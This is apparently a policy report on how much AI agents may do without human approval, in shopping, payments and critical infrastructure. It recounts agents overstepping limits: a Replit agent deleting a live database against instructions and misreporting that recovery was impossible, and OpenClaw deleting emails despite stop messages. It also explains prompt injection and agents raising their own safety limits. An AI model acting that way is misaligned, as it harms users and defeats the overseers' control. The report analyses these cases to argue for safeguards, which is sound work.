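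That July, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit when the agent deleted his live database, although he had told it to change nothing. The agent also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he did. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would keep test databases separate from live ones. A customer who believed the agent would have given up on recoverable data, so an undo function is less useful if users have to rely on the software that made the mistake to tell them whether it can be undone.

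In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described how OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her own computer, began deleting emails from her inbox after she had told it to confirm before acting. It kept going when she sent messages telling it to stop, so she ran to the computer to shut it down. By her account, the inbox was so large that the software condensed its record of the conversation and lost her instruction. She had no company to complain to, since volunteers maintain OpenClaw and she was running it herself.

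In Yue's case the approval rule was a sentence in the agent's memory, and once that sentence disappeared the agent had no rule. Wallet's fingerprint check is safer because the payment can't go through without it, whatever the dot remembers. Sentinel is somewhere in between, because it is separate from Muse and doesn't depend on Muse's memory, but it is also an AI agent and can misjudge a request. These three incidents come from accounts that the people involved chose to publish, so they show ways that agents fail but can't be used to estimate how often.

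### How the law makes a purchase reversible

A mistaken purchase costs the buyer little if they can return it. Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, most people who buy goods online can cancel within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The seller must refund the price and the standard delivery charge, and the buyer usually pays the return postage. Since June 2026, EU law has also required online sellers to provide a withdrawal button, which an agent could presumably press as easily as a person.

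A right to return goods affects the rule about prior approval by changing *L*, the loss from a wrong action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent chooses the wrong €60 jumper once in every 100 purchases, and that checking an order takes 20 cents' worth of the shopper's time. If the shopper can't return the jumper, checking prevents an average loss of 60 cents per order, so it is worthwhile. If returning it costs €5 in postage and effort, checking prevents an average loss of only 5 cents, and the shopper should let the agent buy jumpers by itself. European consumers can therefore sensibly give the same software more freedom than people elsewhere can.

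American shoppers have no general right to cancel an online purchase and depend mostly on the shop's own returns policy. They do have section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted. It applies when a person makes an error while dealing with someone else's "electronic agent", which in 1999 mainly meant an automated ordering system. Imagine a shopper who types 20 cartons of milk instead of 2. The shopper can escape the order if the seller's system gave no chance to prevent or correct the error, and if the shopper

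- promptly tells the seller about the error and that they didn't intend to be bound
- takes reasonable steps to return the goods, or to destroy them if the seller asks
- has not used the goods or benefited from them.

The seller can't remove this right in its terms and conditions. But section 10 helps less with AI agents than its wording suggests. It covers an error "made by the individual", and if Muse orders 20 cartons, the individual made no error. Muse also belongs to the buyer, while the section was written for people dealing with the seller's electronic agent. And most online shops show a summary page before the final click, which gives a chance to correct the order whether or not the buyer's agent uses it. Where its own rules don't apply, section 10 leaves the error to the ordinary law of mistake. Section 14 of the same act lets electronic agents form a contract even if no person reviewed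 what they did.

Buyers who pay by card have a third route, the *chargeback*, in which the buyer's bank reverses a payment and takes the money back from the seller's bank. Buyers can generally use one when goods never arrive or don't match their description, or when somebody else used the card. OpenAI says that Wallet preserves these protections "for eligible disputes", but an agent's mistake may not qualify. If an agent orders the wrong size of shoe and the shop sends that size, the shop has done nothing wrong, so the buyer would have to argue that the charge was unauthorised. US law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit-card charges at $50, but a charge counts as unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. A shopper who connected a card to an agent so that it could buy things has given it at least some authority. It isn't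 clear how courts will apply these rules about "persons" to software.

### What a refund can't undo

The EU's right of withdrawal doesn't cover the extra milk in this report's first example, because the directive excludes goods that spoil quickly. It also excludes custom-made goods, hotel bookings for particular dates and tickets for events. The milk doesn't matter much because it costs a few dollars, but a non-refundable hotel room might cost a thousand. A shopper who relaxed the agent's rules after months of buying jumpers that were easy to return could find that the agent had booked such a room. A sensible permission would therefore depend on the type of purchase as well as the price.

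Instant bank transfers are worse because once the money has arrived, the sender usually can't recall it without the recipient's consent. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse many fraud victims tricked into sending such transfers, up to £85,000 each, but the rule doesn't cover a customer whose own agent sent the rent to the wrong account. OpenAI's 2025 decision to have its agent refuse banking tasks made good sense for this reason, even though the agent may have been no worse at banking than at ordering groceries.

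An agent can't take back a message or personal data once someone else has seen it. Waghmare and Sufi count a change as truly reversed only if no outsider has seen or acted on it. This also makes a dot's read-only background work less safe than it sounds. Web pages and emails can contain hidden instructions meant for the agent, an attack called *prompt injection*, and an agent that reads them may obey. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that retrieves a password-reset code from Gmail and sends it to a malicious website. The attacker needed the agent to read one thing and contact one website, and a user might have allowed both without thinking about it. OpenAI advises people to connect only the apps that a task needs and to avoid instructions like "Check my email and handle everything". That is good advice, but people may want an always-on agent because it can handle everything. OpenAI says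 that its protections for Dots reduce the risk from hidden instructions but don't remove it.

### Who pays when the agent buys the wrong thing

Fortune (2026) describes an imaginary dispute in which a user tells an agent to find a shirt but not to buy it, and the agent places the order anyway. The shop can show that the order came through the user's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task the user set.

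The table gives the likely result for a US shopper who pays by credit card, depending on what went wrong. Much of the table is a guess about how existing rules will apply, because courts and card networks have had little time to settle these cases.

| What happened | Who probably bears the loss | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The shop sent faulty goods or the wrong item | The shop | A refund or chargeback covers this, whoever placed the order |
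| The agent chose badly and the user approved the order | The user, unless the shop accepts returns | The shop did what it agreed to, and the user saw the items and the total |
| The agent bought something after the user told it not to | Disputed between the user, the shop and the provider | The user gave the agent access to the card, but not permission for this purchase |
| A thief took over the account | The shop or the user's bank | The thief had no authority, and card rules divide the loss according to how the shop and bank checked the buyer's identity |
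| Hidden text on a web page made the agent buy something | Unclear | The charge resembles fraud, but the user's own agent made it |

The fingerprint check in the second row gives the user a chance to notice a mistake, but it also creates good evidence that the user agreed to the purchase. If the user approves 100 orders without reading them and the hundredth is wrong, the check hasn't caught the mistake but has moved its cost from the shop or the provider to the user. The companies can fairly reply that somebody has to be responsible for reading the total, though that reply is stronger for a single coat than for a basket of 60 groceries.

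Payment networks mostly administer disputes over purchases rather than pay for them. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that under a deal announced in June, users would be able to set spending caps, restrict which shops an agent may use, and require approvals, while Visa handles fraud detection, chargebacks and refunds. In a chargeback, Visa decides which side has the better claim under its rules, and the loser is normally the shop or the card-issuing bank. Global News, a Canadian broadcaster, reports that banks and retailers are concerned about agents overspending or buying the wrong item, and about customers who then say they never authorised the purchase. Visa says the feature will have built-in spending limits and mandatory approvals, and will work only at approved merchants. It also says its system will help shops recognise trusted agents, which should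 settle whether an agent placed an order but not whether the customer had told it to.

Sellers can also refuse to deal with agents. Steele reports that Amazon almost immediately moved to block Muse from shopping on its site, and that United Airlines announced limits on agents' access in November. Companies' motives vary, and Amazon sells through its own assistants, but a seller that expects to pay for other companies' mistakes can reasonably object.

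The agent's provider is missing from most of these arrangements. By the usual economic argument for liability, it should bear at least some of the cost, because it designed the software and can see and fix errors across all its users. But consumer software companies generally cap what they owe customers in their terms of use. Tribunals have had less trouble assigning responsibility when the agent belongs to the seller. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice about refunds that its chatbot gave a passenger, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A provider whose agent buys a shirt against instructions could face a similar argument, but only if the customer thinks one shirt is worth a claim.

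### Small errors and large numbers

Few people would make that claim, which is a problem because agents may make many wrong purchases. Suppose that 10 million people have a shopping agent, each agent makes one purchase a day, and one purchase in 10,000 is wrong. (These figures are illustrative, but 10 million users is a reasonable assumption, since OpenAI says that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week.) The agents then make 1,000 wrong purchases a day, or 365,000 a year. If each purchase costs $30 and nobody gets a refund, users lose about $11 million a year.

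Yet each user would see an error only once in 10,000 days, or about 27 years, so the agent would look perfect to almost everyone. If the typical loss is $30, users would have good reason to turn off approvals. But if a tenth of the errors could not be reversed, 100 people a day would be stuck with one, and some would lose much more than $30. Only the provider, and perhaps the payment network, would have enough data to notice a pattern in the errors.

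Many errors can also occur at once, as when copies of the grid agent shared a flaw. A faulty update that spoiled 4% of one day's purchases would cause 400,000 errors, more than the ordinary rate produces in a year. A cap on each person's spending limits the damage to that person but does not prevent errors from affecting many people at once. The provider would need its own limit, such as one that pauses purchases when returns or complaints rise suddenly.

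### Should adults choose for themselves?

There is a good case for letting consumers decide how much their agents do without asking. Approval prompts burden a busy parent more than someone who enjoys browsing, and Horvitz's thresholds for acting or asking depend on such differences. People who find websites hard to use because of a disability may gain the most from an agent that acts alone. If someone is willing to risk $50 a week on an agent's choice of groceries, it is hard to see why a regulator or OpenAI should stop them. Both companies' settings already tend to allow this.

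The argument works best when the choice is informed and the loss is the chooser's own. Some people can't judge the risk well. OpenAI restricts Dots on its Pro and Plus plans to users aged 18 and over, but an age limit doesn't protect an adult with dementia, or someone in a manic episode who tells the agent to buy whatever they mention. A fingerprint scan lets the bank confirm who is holding the phone, but not whether they understand the order. A low default spending cap that takes a day to raise would help these users more than another confirmation prompt. It would annoy other users a little, but that seems justified.

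The choice can also be less free than it looks, because companies that profit from purchases write the prompts. Visa's Jack Forestell expects people to approve most purchases by hand at first (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026). After a thousand approvals, he suggested, "your agent says, 'Do you want me to just not check?'" Users may well want that for groceries. But Visa earns money from card payments, and OpenAI charged merchants 4% on purchases through Instant Checkout, a shopping feature it has since dropped. An agent that asks for more freedom when its user is most tired of prompts isn't giving neutral advice. Users would do better to set wider permissions on a settings page that also shows the agent's record of mistakes and refunds.

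In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority can act against misleading or aggressive selling, and since April 2025 it has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court first. So far, British regulators' visible attention to personal agents has been about data. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, said on 2 December that OpenAI had agreed to voluntary monitoring as Dots reached British users, and it had used almost the same words about Muse on 24 November. KBY Technologies' *ICO Says OpenAI Agreed to Voluntary Monitoring of Dots* (2026), from a small technology outlet, calls the scheme "lighter than it sounds". A voluntary scheme lets a regulator watch early on, but it provides no remedy for a user who has lost money.

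A user's consent is a weaker justification for an agent's autonomy when other people bear the loss. OpenAI says, for example, that a dot can spot a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and help rearrange the shifts, but the volunteers never chose the dot's settings. An inbox also contains other people's private information. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group, said in a statement quoted by Fast Company Middle East that the consequences of agents' errors "aren't just a bad recommendation or a creepy ad". So a user who may let an agent buy returnable goods without asking, up to a cap, shouldn't automatically be able to let it send messages or disclose data without asking. Those actions should require prior approval by default even when they cost nothing, and a provider could reasonably make that default hard to remove for messages to people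 the user has never contacted. The customer's consent is an even weaker justification in consumer services where a mistake can injure someone, such as driverless cars or the Utah pilot in which an AI prescribes acne treatments.

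## What may AI do without approval in power, water and other critical systems?

Machines at power and water companies make millions of decisions a day without human approval, and have done so for decades, even though customers bear most of the loss when the equipment goes wrong and did not choose its settings. Very few of these machines use AI. Where companies have introduced AI, it mostly gives advice, so simple devices have more freedom than sophisticated ones. There are good reasons for this difference, but they are stronger in some parts of a plant than in others.

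### How a control system is layered

At a water plant, a sensor measures the chlorine in the treated water and a dosing pump adds more. A *controller*, a small industrial computer, compares the sensor's reading with a target and adjusts the pump's speed. If it does this ten times a second, it makes 864,000 adjustments a day. Operators in a control room monitor readings and alarms and set the target, but nobody approves the individual adjustments.

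Many plants also have an *independent safety system*, with its own sensor, logic and shutoff. It stops the pump if the chlorine passes a fixed limit, whatever target the operators have set. Engineers keep it separate so that a single fault or intruder can't defeat both the controls and the protection. In 2017 attackers broke into the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant with malware that researchers named Triton. They apparently made a mistake that shut the plant down, which led to their discovery. If the malware had worked, the plant could have kept running without its automatic protection against an explosion or a gas leak.

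A water plant's protections against a wrong setting would work equally well whether a person or an AI agent entered it. In February 2021 an operator in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the target for sodium hydroxide, which is caustic in large amounts, jump from 100 parts per million to 11,100, and changed it back at once. Officials reported a hack, though a former city manager later said an employee had probably done it by accident. Officials also said the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers, and that sensors would have raised an alarm before then.

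What an agent may safely do therefore depends on the layer it can reach. If it proposes a new chlorine target, an operator has time to review the proposal. If it replaces the controller, it makes too many adjustments for anyone to approve, and people can only set the range it must stay within. The independent safety system is a physical version of Safin and Balta's fence. If the agent can change that system's limit, it can remove the protection that makes the other two arrangements tolerable.

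### What has long been automatic

Power grids have the fastest automatic protection. A *protective relay* measures the current and voltage on a line and opens a circuit breaker if the readings indicate a fault. Other devices keep the grid's frequency steady. The times below are typical but vary between grids.

| What acts | How quickly | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Protective relay and circuit breaker | About a tenth of a second | Disconnects a faulty line |
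| Automatic load shedding | Under a second once frequency falls too low | Cuts off whole districts to save the rest |
| Generator governors and batteries | Within seconds | Raise or lower output as frequency drifts |
| Automatic generation control | New signals every few seconds | Brings frequency back to its exact target |
| Control-room operators | Minutes | Reroute power, call on reserves, reconnect customers |

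A short calculation shows why people are too slow for most of this. Frequency, which is normally 50 Hz in Europe, drops when demand exceeds generation. If nothing responds, it begins to fall at about

shortfall × 50 ÷ (2 × *H*) hertz per second

Here the shortfall is a fraction of the running generators' capacity, and *H* is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in their spinning parts could supply their full output. With a 5% shortfall and an *H* of 4 seconds, frequency falls by about 0.3 Hz per second. Britain starts cutting off customers at 48.8 Hz, which such a grid would reach in just under four seconds, about as long as an operator needs to read the first alarm.

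This protection can cause a lot of harm by design. On 9 August 2019, the British grid lost several generators after a lightning strike, and automatic load shedding disconnected about 1.1 million customers without anyone's approval. Local network companies reconnected them within about 45 minutes, but some trains had shut down when the frequency fell and needed a technician to restart them. Waiting for a person to approve the disconnections would probably have been worse, because more generators could have shut down and blacked out the rest of the country. In the rule for prior approval, the harm from waiting, *w*, was therefore very large.

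Speed alone doesn't justify letting a system act without approval. A relay compares a few measurements with settings that engineers chose in advance, so they can test its response to nearly every combination of readings and approve the rule once instead of approving each action. They couldn't test a large neural network as thoroughly, even if it responded just as fast. Even so, several per cent of protection-system operations are wrong, according to yearly counts by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids.

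Data centres and other very large users of power may soon leave grid operators even less time to act. NERC issued a voluntary guideline on these users in May 2026. According to *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, NERC has seen them cut their demand, or make it swing rapidly, within seconds, which leaves operators little or no time to respond. More of the grid's defence will probably have to be automatic, whether or not any of it uses AI.

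### What CISA and its partners advise

The most direct official advice on AI near such machinery is the December 2025 guidance from CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and their partners. In a table of risks, the agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. One reason is that a model can give operators plausible but false information. The agencies define safety as physical safety, but they don't say what counts as a safety decision. Changing the chlorine target probably does. Even an administrative task such as scheduling pump maintenance can affect safety if an agent postpones a repair to a pump that the safety system depends on.

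CISA recommends that operators "limit active control" of equipment by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays, but it stops short of a ban. The concern about delays is probably that some AI systems, especially those running in a distant data centre, are too slow for the job, since adding a person would make a control loop even slower. If so, the remedy is to keep those systems out of fast loops altogether. CISA also warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. If an AI system updates control logic, CISA wants a safety threshold or a reading from another sensor to trigger human intervention.

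AI has controlled industrial equipment in a few places for years. Google said in 2018 that an AI system was directly adjusting the cooling in several of its data centres. It chose new settings every five minutes, and the local control system checked them against fixed limits before applying them. Operators could switch back to conventional automation at any time. In 2022 the industrial controls company Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR reported that an AI system had run a distillation column at a JSR plant for 35 days without human intervention. Both accounts come from the companies involved, and Yokogawa had a product to sell. Neither system controlled a public power or water supply, and a 35-day run is unlikely to reveal a fault that appears once in ten years.

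Google's arrangement resembles the fallback that CISA recommends. Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to traditional automation or manual operation, and operators should decide in advance how poor the AI's output must be before that happens. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need to take over when it fails, and may miss safety information that the AI missed. They suggest training staff to check its output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or a machine's vibration. A plant could test whether staff can still take over by having each shift run the process without AI for a few hours every month.

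AI that only gives advice can also cause trouble by raising false alarms. CISA tells operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose that software checks 2,000 pump readings a day and wrongly reports a fault in 0.5% of them, while a real fault occurs once a month. It will raise about 300 false alarms for every real one, and an operator who has dismissed hundreds of false alarms may well dismiss the real one too. The agencies' example of a business case, software that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, lists only the risk that the company might replace equipment too early. It leaves out the risk of a missed failure, which could cost far more, particularly if the company has stopped inspecting the generator by hand.

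Much of the advice concerns what the AI can access. CISA prefers systems in which the plant sends data to the AI, which has no persistent connection back into the plant. An agent working from exported data can't change a chlorine setting, so its recommendations have to go through a person and the plant's *change management*, the procedure for assessing and approving changes. Because vendors increasingly build AI features into their equipment, the agencies also tell operators to insist on being able to disable those features in equipment they buy.

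The document is voluntary. The agencies state that it imposes no requirements and overrides no existing legal duties. A water company would break no rule just by ignoring it, but its lawyers might find the company harder to defend after an accident.

### Four modes of human oversight

The guidance doesn't say which tasks need which kind of supervision, but *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) does. The paper, from the Arctic University of Norway, concentrates on robots and other AI that acts on the physical world, and it distinguishes four modes of oversight.

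| Mode | What people do | Tasks assigned to it |
|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop (full autonomy) | Nothing routinely, but designers build in limits and a fallback | Routine operation; balancing loads within milliseconds; stopping electrical failures from spreading |
| Human on the loop (supervision) | Watch, and interrupt or take over if necessary | Predictive maintenance; steady operation |
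| Human in the loop (prior approval) | Approve each action before it happens | Restoring service; reconfiguring the system; other decisions with serious consequences |
| Human in command | Set the goals, safety limits and thresholds for involving people | Crises, disaster recovery and large-scale failures |

A company could use several of these modes at once, or switch between them. For water systems, Sharma and Pursiainen recommend supervision for routine inspection and prior approval for interventions that affect safety or supply. A robot could photograph cracks inside a water main while a technician watches, but a person would decide whether to close the main. Human in command is a different kind of mode, because someone has to set the goals and limits of every system, including a fully autonomous one.

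Prior approval suits the restoration of service because the work is already slow, a reason Sharma and Pursiainen don't mention. Reconnecting a grid takes hours, and engineers bring areas back in stages because connecting too much at once can cause another collapse. A few minutes of review before each stage adds little to the total, though the same delay would make a protective relay useless.

### Does full automation fail under surprise?

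Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI copes with the ordinary variation in its training data but not with events outside it. In such events, it may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. They add that infrastructure is prone to *normal accidents*, a term from a 1984 book by the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, as power grids are. The parts of such systems interact in complex ways, so small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that each failure leads to the next before anyone can work out what is happening.

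Perrow began with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where operators overrode an automatic system that was working correctly. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. Emergency pumps started automatically, as designed, but the operators believed there was too much water in the system and cut the flow. About half of the reactor's core melted.

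Human operators also made matters worse in the blackout that cut power across mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. An expert panel found no single cause. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission system operators, lists the interacting factors the panel identified, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected. According to Agora Energiewende, a German think tank, operators trying to calm the oscillations pushed the voltage higher. Generators then began to disconnect, and each disconnection raised the voltage further. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that the cascade lasted about 90 seconds and that restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

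That cascade is also evidence against simple automation. Disconnecting at high voltage protects a single generator from damage, but it is disastrous when many generators do it together. A similar but smaller failure happened in Virginia in July 2024. NERC found that a fault on one power line caused a series of brief voltage dips. Many data centres had backup systems that switched to their own power after three dips within a minute, so the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand almost at once. Each backup system worked as intended, and the problem arose because so many followed the same rule. Copies of one AI agent with a shared flaw could cause the same problem, and engineers could not look up the agents' rule in a manual beforehand.

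Sharma and Pursiainen concede that stress, too much information and bias degrade human decisions in a crisis, and they write that neither AI nor human judgement is sufficient alone. But they credit people with a better grasp of context, moral judgement and the ability to improvise. There is good evidence that people can improvise. In March 2011 the tsunami that wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant also knocked out most of the cooling at its neighbour, Fukushima Daini. With no procedure telling them to do so, about 200 workers there hauled some nine kilometres of heavy cable into place by hand, restored power to the pumps and prevented a meltdown in all four reactors.

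The workers at Daini had about two days to respond, though, while the operators in Spain had 90 seconds once the cascade began. The risk of surprise is therefore a strong reason to leave recovery to people, but a weak reason to put them in charge of the first minute. The table of oversight modes fits this view better than the argument behind the table does, because it allows full autonomy for stopping electrical failures from spreading, and many surprises begin there.

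Sharma and Pursiainen also report no experiment testing the claim that AI fails in unexpected situations. Their description of AI fits a model that forecasts demand from past data better than it fits the strongest language models of late 2026, which can often reason through problems with no close precedent. This ability alone doesn't make them fit to run a grid, because an inventive agent can still be wrong about voltage. But whether a particular system can handle unexpected situations should be tested in a simulator, and the result may change from one year's models to the next.

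### Three sectors compared

Electricity, nuclear power and telecommunications companies all use AI, but they let it do different things. The table describes typical practice, and each column has exceptions.

| | Electricity | Nuclear power | Telecommunications |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI acts without approval | Checks requests and raises alerts, without operating equipment | Searches and sorts documents | Tunes radio equipment and fixes some faults, within set limits |
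| AI only recommends | How to handle planned outages; which equipment to maintain | Which equipment may need attention | Larger or riskier fixes |
| People keep | Real-time control of the grid | The reactor's controls | Goals and limits, and usually major changes to the core network |

### Electricity: advice, and some doubt about what counts as advice

PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, DC. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, its chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), writes that "we're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid" and that the operator's discretion matters more than ever. PJM already uses HyperQ, a tool from Google's Tapestry project, to read applications from companies that want to connect new power plants. HyperQ checks, for example, whether applicants have shown that they control the site. An error in this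 work could delay a power plant but couldn't black out a city. Khan also lists possible uses, such as planning outages and estimating when transformers will wear out, and nearly all of them would inform a person's decision.

In Texas, ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) likewise describes machine learning as a way to give operators insights and recommendations at critical moments. But the line between advising and deciding is not always clear. Software at American grid operators typically recalculates every five minutes how much each power plant should produce, based partly on forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine. If a model produces those forecasts, its mistakes can change the plants' output even though it never issues a command.

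PJM's refusal is a policy that its managers could change. NERC's standards require certified operators at the desks that run the grid in real time, but this is a rule about staffing. According to an Energy Central opinion post, almost all of NERC's security standards predate generative AI and neither endorse nor prohibit it. Caution is the main thing stopping American grid companies from letting an agent switch lines, though they would still have to satisfy those standards and would remain responsible for the result.

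The most advanced deployment with published details is at the California ISO, which runs most of California's grid. Most of those details come from OATI, the company that built the system. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, by OATI executive Khuhro, reports that AI agents are now used in live operations to check requests to take power plants and lines out of service. Each night they analyse more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes. They compare each request with past ones and flag anomalies, and human reviewers make the final decision. Khuhro calls some of the agents "autonomous", but by themselves they only analyse, monitor and advise.

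The operator itself claims less. In *ISO 2025 Year in Review*, Mainzer (2025), writing as the California ISO's chief executive, describes a pilot that uses language models to help manage planned maintenance. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* explains that the pilot was meant to point staff to the relevant paragraphs in hundreds of documents, not to make predictions. These accounts don't contradict Khuhro's, since the pilot may have grown during 2026 and Khuhro attributes the results to a presentation by a California ISO employee. But the speed is less impressive than it looks, because Khuhro's figure of about 40 hours a day for reviewing outages measures analysts' time, while the eight minutes cover only the software's share. Khuhro doesn't say how long the reviewers now take, or how many dangerous requests the agents fail to flag.

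Khuhro also describes a design from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that might have been useful in Spain. An agent would look for overloads and voltage problems, propose an action, and test it with conventional grid-simulation software. In the half hour before the Spanish grid collapsed, it had oscillated for several minutes at a time. A tool that simulated each remedy might have shown operators its effect on voltage while they could still choose another. The tool would need up-to-date grid data more than it would need autonomy, and it would not need authority to act alone.

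Many utilities aren't ready to give AI even limited autonomy. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance, but that inconsistent results or results they can't audit are holding back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. Such a utility can tolerate an odd maintenance schedule, but if an agent sent a wrong switching order, the utility couldn't tell whether the next one was likely to be wrong too.

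### Nuclear power: automatic protection and licensed people

Nuclear plants have very strict rules for people but are also highly automated. Control rods drop automatically in an emergency, and British reactors are typically designed to need no operator action for roughly the first 30 minutes after a fault, which gives people time to understand it. The industry thus gives its automatic systems the most freedom when the danger is greatest. It can do this because those systems are simple, separate and heavily tested.

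Outside those systems, people keep control. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has long made it a condition of reactor licences that only a licensed operator may work the controls that directly affect a reactor's power. Other equipment that could affect the reactor's power may be operated only with a licensed operator's knowledge and consent. An AI agent can't hold such a licence, so these conditions would bar it from the controls even though they don't mention AI. The conditions could change, since the NRC has been rewriting its rules under a 2025 presidential order.

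The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators have published a joint paper on AI (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024). According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines*, it discusses how to manage a system based on the consequences of its failure and its level of autonomy. An AI tool that searches maintenance records scores low on both, while one that moved control rods would score high. NucNet, a nuclear news agency, quotes the regulators' view that success depends on "the right balance of trust" between operators and AI. The regulators state that the paper represents neither requirements nor guidance, despite the magazine's headline, and it doesn't set how much autonomy a plant's managers may allow.

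Nuclear News' *NRC issues strategic plan for reviewing AI in nuclear applications* (2023) reported that the NRC expected licence applications involving AI within a few years. The NRC's plan outlined four levels of use, in which AI gives insights, collaborates with people, operates under their supervision or runs without them. The best-known deployment so far, at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, is at the lowest of these levels. It is a generative AI tool from Atomic Canyon that helps staff search technical documents. The plant's owner, PG&E, and the vendor describe it similarly, and neither suggests that it controls anything. The tool could still do harm if it found the wrong version of a procedure, so staff need to check the document itself and not just the tool's summary.

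### Telecommunications: more freedom, at the edges

Among critical systems, phone and internet networks let software do the most without approval. Older optical networks can switch traffic from a broken cable to a spare one within about 50 milliseconds. Mobile networks have long adjusted some of their own radio settings, and they can put equipment to sleep at night to save power. If one of these adjustments is wrong, a few streets may have slow internet until the software reverses it. Such adjustments are good candidates for autonomy because a mistake does little harm, affects a small area and is easy to undo.

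TM Forum, an industry association, rates networks on a scale that resembles the one for cars.

- **Level 0 (manual):** people do the work, with software helping them to monitor the network.
- **Level 1 (assisted):** the system carries out repetitive tasks that people have set up.
- **Level 2 (partial):** it runs some parts of the network by itself under certain conditions.
- **Level 3 (conditional):** it senses changes as they happen and adjusts itself within particular areas of the network.
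- **Level 4 (high):** it analyses and decides across several areas, and can act on a predicted problem before customers notice it.
- **Level 5 (full):** it does all this for every service and area, throughout the network's life.

TM Forum also divides the work into setting goals, gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. At level 3 people still share in the decisions, whereas at level 4 the system makes them and people mainly help set the goals. Level 4 doesn't require a person to approve each action, but an operator can still require approval for some.

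Several operators have aimed for level 4, including China Mobile, which set 2025 as its target. They usually apply the level to particular tasks, such as handling faults in the radio network, so a company can truthfully advertise level 4 while engineers run much of its network by hand. TM Forum's members also include equipment makers that sell the automation. In 2025 Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud announced RAN Guardian, an AI agent for finding and correcting problems in Deutsche Telekom's mobile network. The announcement is evidence of what the operator and its supplier were building, but judging how much freedom the agent should have also requires knowing how often it made a problem worse.

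Telecommunications has no rule comparable to the nuclear industry's licensing of operators, but mistakes in the core of a network can have severe consequences. In July 2022 engineers at Rogers, a Canadian operator, removed a filter during an upgrade, and a flood of routing data overwhelmed the core routers. More than 12 million customers lost service, most of them for about a day, and many couldn't call emergency services. Rogers' staff had trouble finding the cause because their management network depended on the one that had failed. A review by Xona Partners for Canada's telecoms regulator found that Rogers had first rated the seven-phase upgrade as high risk. After the early phases went well, an algorithm changed the rating to low, and the sixth phase brought down the network.

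## Who approves structural changes to a critical system?

The Rogers outage began when engineers removed a filter. This was a *structural change*, a change to how a system is built or governed, such as its control logic, safety limits or access rights. An operational action stays within the existing limits, as when an agent at the water plant speeds up a dosing pump. The agent makes a structural change if it rewrites the pump's control program, raises the threshold of the chlorine alarm or gives a contractor a login.

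### Why changing a limit needs a stricter rule

Suppose the chlorine alarm sounds at 3.5 milligrams per litre, a little under the US limit of 4 for drinking water. One night the agent mistakenly doses the water to 5, the alarm sounds, and an operator corrects the dose. Now suppose that a month earlier the agent had raised the alarm threshold to 6 because the alarm kept going off for no good reason. That change didn't itself alter the water and may have looked sensible, but with the higher threshold, no alarm sounds and the overdosed water reaches customers.

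In the invented grid company, the fence around the agent keeps the average loss at £50 per switching order, compared with £5,000 without it. If someone removes the fence and the agent issues 100 orders before anybody notices, the expected loss rises by £495,000. Removing the fence moves no switch, so a reviewer who looked only at the immediate effect would think the change harmless.

Attackers have used both kinds of action together. In December 2015, intruders in three Ukrainian power companies' networks remotely opened circuit breakers, which cut off power to about 225,000 customers. They also overwrote the built-in software of devices that connected substations to the control rooms. Crews drove out and closed the breakers by hand, and the power was back within about six hours. But the companies couldn't control some substations remotely for months.

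It isn't always clear whether a change is structural. For example, a new chlorine target affects every later dose until someone changes it again. A workable test is whether a change alters what the system may do, what can stop it, or who can control it. Moving the target within its approved range does none of these, but widening the range changes what the system may do. The company should list beforehand which changes count as structural, because an agent that classifies its own changes can misclassify them.

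### The precedent in change management

Engineers had good reasons to want a veto over structural changes long before anyone proposed AI agents. In 1974 a chemical plant at Flixborough, in England, kept running while one of its six reactors was out of service. Workers bridged the gap with a temporary pipe sketched in chalk on the workshop floor, and no suitably qualified engineer checked the design. Two months later the pipe gave way, and the explosion killed 28 people. Formal change management is meant to ensure that someone checks such a change before it is made. CISA's guidance applies the same procedure to an AI system's recommendations.

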